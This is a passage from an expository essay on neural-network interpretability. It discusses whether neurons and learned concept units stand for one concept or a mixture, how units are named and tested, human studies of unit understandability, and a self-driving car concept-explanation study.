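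Anthropic published its own study in November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. Each neuron in these models adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the network's running state. Shone and Dunlap translated these contributions into words and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

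The John neuron has unrelated causes but a consistent effect, so it is clean for predicting what the network will do next but not for identifying what the network detected. The driving model's mixed unit could pass the same test if it always favoured stopping. The 1% figure therefore doesn't measure how many neurons respond to several concepts in different inputs.

Neurons seem to be competitive with learned concept vectors. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labels, much like sparse autoencoders. Researchers also don't need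 to train anything to get neurons, so there is no second random seed to affect the results.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 article by Anthropic researchers in Transformer Circuits Thread, keeps the older view that neurons contribute to several features depending on the context. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) take a position in between in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They compared neurons' weights with every word in the model's vocabulary and observed that neurons with one coherent meaning match a few words strongly and the rest hardly at all, which gives them high kurtosis. For other neurons, they search for rotations that produce this pattern. The method needs no data, but it needs a vocabulary, which an image network like the driving model lacks.

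### Names for discovered concepts

A network can have thousands of neurons or concept vectors, too many for people to inspect, so researchers use other models to name them. For images, CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list fits each picture in a set. It then labels each neuron with the word whose scores rise and fall most like the neuron's activations across the pictures. For text, a 2023 OpenAI project had GPT-4 describe a neuron after reading passages that activated it. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The description was scored by how well these predictions matched the real activations.

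These procedures give each unit one name, even when it mixes several concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) notes that forcing a single description on a mixed neuron leads to vague generalisations, and instead repeatedly revises descriptions in response to the neuron's activations. A vague name can still be accurate enough to score well, as "things at a junction" would be for the driving model's mixed unit.

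A precise name has the opposite weakness, because it can cover only the most common meaning. The automatic description of the John neuron doesn't mention John. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that is also occasionally used for tornadoes. A description based on typical examples could easily miss this second use.

A description of a neuron can score highly even if it doesn't fit everything that activates the neuron. Using descriptions written by AI agents, Tigges and colleagues could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Suppose such a test has 100 activating passages and 100 random ones, and the description fits only 90 of the activating passages. A judge who follows the description gets those 90 right, and also all the random passages if none of them happens to fit. That is 190 out of 200, or 95%, even though 10 of the activating passages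 have nothing to do with the description. (The real descriptions may have lost their 5% in other ways.) A harder test would replace the random passages with ones that resemble the described concept, and would look separately at the activations that the description doesn't explain.

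## How can anyone tell whether a learned concept is one concept or several?

Sawada and Nakamura called one of the driving model's units entangled because it responds to a sign, signals and cars. But all three can require a driver to stop, so the unit may stand for a single concept, "reason to stop".

### Three objects or one reason?

People can recognise and name "a reason to stop", which is all the usual definition of a concept requires. Many ordinary concepts group things that look different. "Vehicle" covers both bicycles and lorries, and people treat it as one concept. Training on the action labels also encourages a network to learn what the three objects have in common.

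On the other hand, people also have a name for each object, can change one without the others, and sometimes need to know which one mattered. An investigator who asks why a car braked learns little from "there was a reason to stop". A shared name is also weak evidence of a single concept, because with some ingenuity one can find a phrase for almost any set of objects. "Things at a junction", for example, fits the same heat map.

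A name is more convincing if it correctly predicts responses that nobody had seen when they chose it. If the unit stands for "reason to stop", it should respond to a pedestrian stepping into the road and ignore a green signal or a car parked on the far side. A unit that combines detectors for signs, signals and cars should do the opposite.

### Alignment with a person's concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define a good match between learned and human concepts in terms of cause and effect. They imagine a person with one knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the network's units. The person turns the "red light" knob and watches which unit moves. If they can work out which unit corresponds to the knob, they can give the unit the same name. A unit is *aligned* with a human concept g if it meets two conditions:

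- While g stays fixed, forcing any other concept to change leaves the unit unchanged.
- As g increases, the unit's average value always rises or always falls.

They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second is needed because a unit can depend on a single concept and still be unreadable. For example, a unit might depend only on the distance to the car ahead, but be high at 10 and 30 metres and low at 20.

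Whether the driving model's unit is aligned depends on whose concepts one starts from. If a person has separate knobs for signs, signals and cars, the unit fails the first condition if moving the car changes its value while the signal stays the same. It could pass for someone with a "reason to stop" knob, provided that its value stays the same whichever reason applies. Marconato and colleagues accept this dependence. For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" in an explanation that would mean nothing to a patient.

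They also let a group of units jointly represent a group of compatible concepts, as when two units give an object's position in polar coordinates. People must be able to anticipate how the units will change, and the mixing must be reversible. The mixing is not reversible if a single unit has the same high value for a sign, a signal or a car, because nobody can tell from the value which object is present. That unit can represent the broader concept but not the three narrower ones.

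This definition starts from human vocabulary, so it leaves out useful concepts that people lack. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large vision models may owe some of their success to "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. The paper offers this as one interpretation of its results and doesn't test it.

So a unit that people can't name, like many of C-SENN's, isn't necessarily a mixture. Researchers may also have tested it on too few kinds of image. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a paper on neurons in monkeys' visual system, reports that some neurons looked uninterpretable until researchers used more varied pictures. People can also understand something before they can name it. One participant who adjusted the units of a digit model for Ross and colleagues compared it to a game in which "you know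 what you mean but there's not an agreed upon word for it".

### Measuring without the true factors

Computing the DCI score requires knowing the true factors, and Kazhdan and colleagues point out that nobody knows them in most practical cases. Annotators can only record the factors they perceive. Researchers working with real images have used several substitutes.

The most common test is to compare units with annotated attributes. This can mislead when attributes occur together. If cars and red lights often appear in the same images, a unit for cars will also match the label "red light" fairly well. A unit that matches its own label well may also contain other information. Marconato and colleagues describe a network trained with labels for an object's shape and size, but not its position. One can then train a classifier to predict, from the shape and size units, which corner of the picture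 the object is nearest to. If the classifier does better than chance, the units contain information about position, even if they match their own labels accurately.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples. They show that looking for the best unit for a concept and looking for the best concept for a unit can give different matches. For example, the best available unit for "stop sign" might fit "junction" better.

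Another substitute is to measure how much the region where a unit responds overlaps with a region that people have outlined and labeled, as in Bau and colleagues' *Network Dissection*. Colin and colleagues object that this can only find concepts in the list of labels, and that matching a label is not the same as being understandable. Overlap also can't distinguish properties of the same object. If a unit responds to the pixels of a red sports car, it could stand for "car", "red" or "sporty".

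Automatic scoring replaces the human judge with another model. CLIP, for example, can measure how well a description fits the parts of the pictures where a unit responds most strongly. A unit that mixes several concepts can still score high if those concepts appear in the same places. A crop around a traffic signal often includes a sign, so a unit that mixes the two can score well.

### Eight versions of one scene

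All of these substitutes can go wrong because signs, signals and cars occur together in ordinary photographs. Editing the photographs removes this problem. Take a street scene and make a version for every combination of a stop sign, a red signal and a stationary car ahead, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 images. Then record the unit's value for each. These responses are invented:

| Objects in the scene | Pure signal unit | Mixture | "Reason to stop" unit |
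|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Signal | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Car | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sign, signal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sign, car | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Signal, car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Each object is absent from four versions and present in four otherwise identical ones, so its average effect is the average of four differences:

| Object added | Pure signal unit | Mixture | "Reason to stop" unit |
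|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Signal | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Car | 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

The averages identify the pure unit, but the other two both look like mixtures. What distinguishes them is how the objects combine. Adding a signal raises the mixture by 0.3 whatever else is in the scene. It raises the "reason to stop" unit by 0.9 in an empty scene and by nothing if there is already a sign or a car, because the unit has *saturated*. For any two objects, one can calculate

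(value with both) − (value with the first) − (value with the second) + (value with neither)

For the signal and the car, this is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the mixture and 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9 for the "reason to stop" unit.

We can use the same table to test alignment with "reason to stop". Seven of the eight scenes contain a reason to stop, and across them the third unit stays at 0.9, as the first condition requires, while the mixture varies between 0.2 and 1.0.

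A mixture of three detectors could produce the same column if the unit has an upper limit and any one object brings it close to that limit, so saturation alone doesn't prove that the unit stands for "reason to stop". The pedestrian and the green signal would help distinguish these two possibilities. Steady increases don't prove that a unit is a mixture, since a unit for "how busy the junction is" would also increase with every object. A unit for "junction" would have the same high value in all eight versions, including the empty one, which would show that the heat map had been misleading.

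The test has practical limits. Editing can leave traces or produce scenes unlike anything in the training data, so one would need many scenes and some control edits, such as removing a litter bin. In the driving model, one would have to read the unit's value before the model sets all but the seven largest values to zero, because otherwise a change in another unit could zero it out. The number of versions of each scene doubles with every object tested, so testing all 21 labelled driving concepts would take 2²¹ versions, or about two million. A heat map is therefore still useful for choosing which objects to test.

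The closest published test is in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). Klotz and colleagues built two sets of synthetic image pairs, in which the two images in each pair differ in exactly one attribute. Their score measures whether the unit that best matches an attribute responds selectively and in the expected direction when that attribute changes. For autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2, adding more units could lower the score, and they recommend moderate sizes. Such pairs can show that a unit mixes attributes, but they won't show whether it saturates, because they change only one attribute at a time.

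Marconato and colleagues also prefer scores based on interventions, but they point out that no existing score suits human concepts that influence one another. For example, changing the concept "red light" also changes "reason to stop".

### Do separate units help people?

The reconstruction task that Ross and colleagues designed, in which people adjust a model's units to turn one example into another, allows a direct comparison between DCI scores and human performance. Fifteen people recruited online tried three models of simple shapes, and another fifteen tried three models of curves that combined a straight line with a sine wave. A model's completion rate is the share of targets that people matched to within 90% instead of skipping:

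| Model | DCI, shapes | Completed, shapes | DCI, curves | Completed, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
| True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |

Completion rose with the DCI score on both datasets. Each dataset had only three models, but interviews support the same interpretation. People who understood the controls moved them deliberately, and people who didn't tried them one after another while watching the percentage.

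A simpler quiz gave a misleading result. Participants saw a curve and guessed whether one hidden unit was low, medium or high, with example curves to help them. They were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder but only 65% for the true factors. Interviews suggested that people were matching pictures without trying to understand the units. The true factors also included the phase of the wave, whose lowest and highest values look almost identical. Recognising typical examples is therefore a poor test of whether a unit stands for one thing.

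Another 105 participants each used one model of handwritten digits. They completed 38% of the targets with an ordinary five-unit autoencoder, 62% with a β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence among units, and 73% with a version also trained on digit labels. The reconstruction task needs a model that can turn its units back into a picture, so it doesn't work on the driving model, which has a discriminator instead of a decoder.

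### Predicting when a unit responds

Most image-recognition networks have no decoder either. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a task that works for any unit. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The study covered 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

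People chose correctly about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't help, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. In these trials, the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. Performance fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks. It fell almost to chance with computer-generated examples in place of photographs.

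This fall matters for mixed units. If a unit responds more strongly to signals than to signs, its top images may show only signals, and people would do well on the easy version without learning that the unit also responds to signs. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder images should belong to the same "behavioural regime", because the units' values had a single smooth peak. But a smooth distribution doesn't guarantee that strong and moderate responses have the same cause.

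Better example images can help somewhat. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar task in which 174 participants predicted units' responses better with images generated by a new method than with those from an older one.

Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the task. They repeated it for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have done no better than guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could apparently eliminate the wrong answer by working out what the unit did not respond to. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses that order, leaving ResNet-50 with about 23 points and ViT-B/32 with about 26.

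They replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. In one, participants clicked where they thought a unit would respond in a new image. In the other, they described the unit in their own words. The main analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people about units of sparse autoencoders, trained on six networks:

| Score | Supervised ViT-B | Four large pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
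| Clicking the right place (chance = 50) | 86 | 71–79.7 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.519 | 0.433–0.458 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.38–3.68 |

People understood the units of the supervised network, which had learned from image labels, better than those of the four models with broader training. They felt most confident about DINOv2, yet it came last on clicking and on agreement, so confidence was a poor measure of understanding. Units that responded to small regions were easier to understand, though this correlation is tentative because it rests on only six networks.

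The study assumes that each autoencoder unit stands for a single concept, but neither the clicking task nor the description task would necessarily reveal a unit that mixes several. Someone who clicked on the traffic light would score well even if the unit also responded to the sign and the car. If most people wrote "traffic light", their descriptions would agree even though they had missed the other two objects.

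Asking people to predict a unit's value on new images is a more demanding test, but it takes time. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study with 21 initial participants, who named two units from example images and then predicted how strongly each would respond to new ones. One unit responded to leafless branches and the other to water. Even with only two units, the experiment took 25 minutes on average.

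Scores for named concepts can help people see what a network relies on when saliency maps don't. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment with pictures of objects that had captions printed on them. Fifty people had to work out whether a network relied on the object or the caption. Only 52% got it right from saliency maps, which is close to guessing. Nearly everyone got it right from scores that measured how much each named concept affected the output. These concepts came from labelled examples, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do as well with concepts learned without labels.

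### A test on a real self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested concept explanations in a self-driving car. They started with a trained motion planner, which ranks possible trajectories for the car, and replaced its last layer with a concept classifier and a new ranking layer that could use only the concept values. The concepts had labels, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A safety driver then tried the car on a closed course or private lot and saw the concept values on a screen.

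Three events changed the driver's understanding of the car:

- The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver blamed the area, but the concept "close to another vehicle" was high. When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it started driving again.
- The car stopped beside a traffic cone, while "approaching stopped vehicle" was high, although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place.
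- The car stopped safely for a cyclist, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious. The planner turned out to have no suitable input for cyclists, and separate safety rules had stopped the car.

Removing the cone was a physical version of editing a scene. It ruled out the driver's explanation, but a single change couldn't show that the concept unit responded only to stopped vehicles. In the first event, the classifier ran alongside the original planner and didn't influence its decisions, so the explanation of that event is less direct than the other two.

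The researchers then showed videos of the events to 120 people online. Half saw the concept explanation, and the others read that the car had learned from human drivers. Participants rated their agreement with the driver's original, mistaken view from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with the concept explanation and 5.46 without it. No group saw a false concept explanation, so some of this large difference could reflect people's willingness to believe any explanation they are shown.

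Many of the concepts were poorly separated, with an average precision of 0.23 and an average recall of 0.77 across all concepts. The unit for stop signs had a recall of 0.84 but a precision of 0.03, so about 97 of every 100 detections were wrong. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that a planner may not have learned to separate the concepts that people want to see. They expect this to matter less in more advanced networks. They also argue that poor separation is useful information, because if a car can't tell red lights from green ones, that probably explains why it fails to stop.

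The cyclist example supports the second argument, because the low reading reflected a real gap in the planner. But a badly trained classifier can also produce a bad reading, and the screen doesn't show which is the cause. The ranking layer chose the original planner's trajectory with a reported accuracy of 95%, using only ten concept values, most of which identified their own concepts badly. Those values probably also contain information that their names don't describe, just as the shape and size units reveal an object's position.

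Kenny and colleagues left a fourth event out of their results, in which the car braked for no visible reason. Further analysis traced the braking to the part of the system that generates possible trajectories, although the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" had seemed to explain it. A concept can therefore have a high value during braking that it did not cause.
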